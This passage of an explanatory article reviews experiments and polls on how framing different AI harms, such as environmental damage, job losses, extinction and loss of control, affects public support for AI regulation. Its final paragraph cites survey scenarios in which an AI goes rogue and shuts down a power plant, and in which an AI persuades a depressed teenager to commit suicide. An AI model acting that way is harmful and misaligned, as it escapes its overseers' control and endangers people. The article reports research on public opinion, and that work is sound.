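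A British experiment supports the same conclusion. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post by a technology founder, describes a March 2026 trial in which Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. The low score for job losses conflicts with the American result, so campaigners can't assume that a message about one concrete harm will work everywhere.

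The same post says that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, and attributes these figures to the Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach works. But Trippenbach and colleagues write that concern has held steady at around 60% in various polls, so the claim that years of warnings have made people less worried is doubtful.

The University of Zurich reports three experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential threats increased fear of them, as such warnings are meant to do. Participants remained more worried about present problems such as discrimination and misinformation, and according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, the warnings did not reduce that worry.

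The best message therefore depends on the campaign's goal. Starting with children or the environment looks sensible for getting signatures on a petition for AI regulation, but anger about a data centre may not do much to convince people that AI could cause a catastrophe. There is some sign that worry can spread from one harm to another. In Brodeur and colleagues' experiment, the negative text discussed only energy and emissions, but it also lowered people's expectations of AI's impact on humanity by 10.5 points on the 200-point scale.

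Messages can also make loss of control concrete. In Toscano and Stone's survey, 69% of voters wanted major penalties for a company whose AI went rogue and shut down a power plant, almost as many as the 70% who wanted them for a company whose AI persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide.
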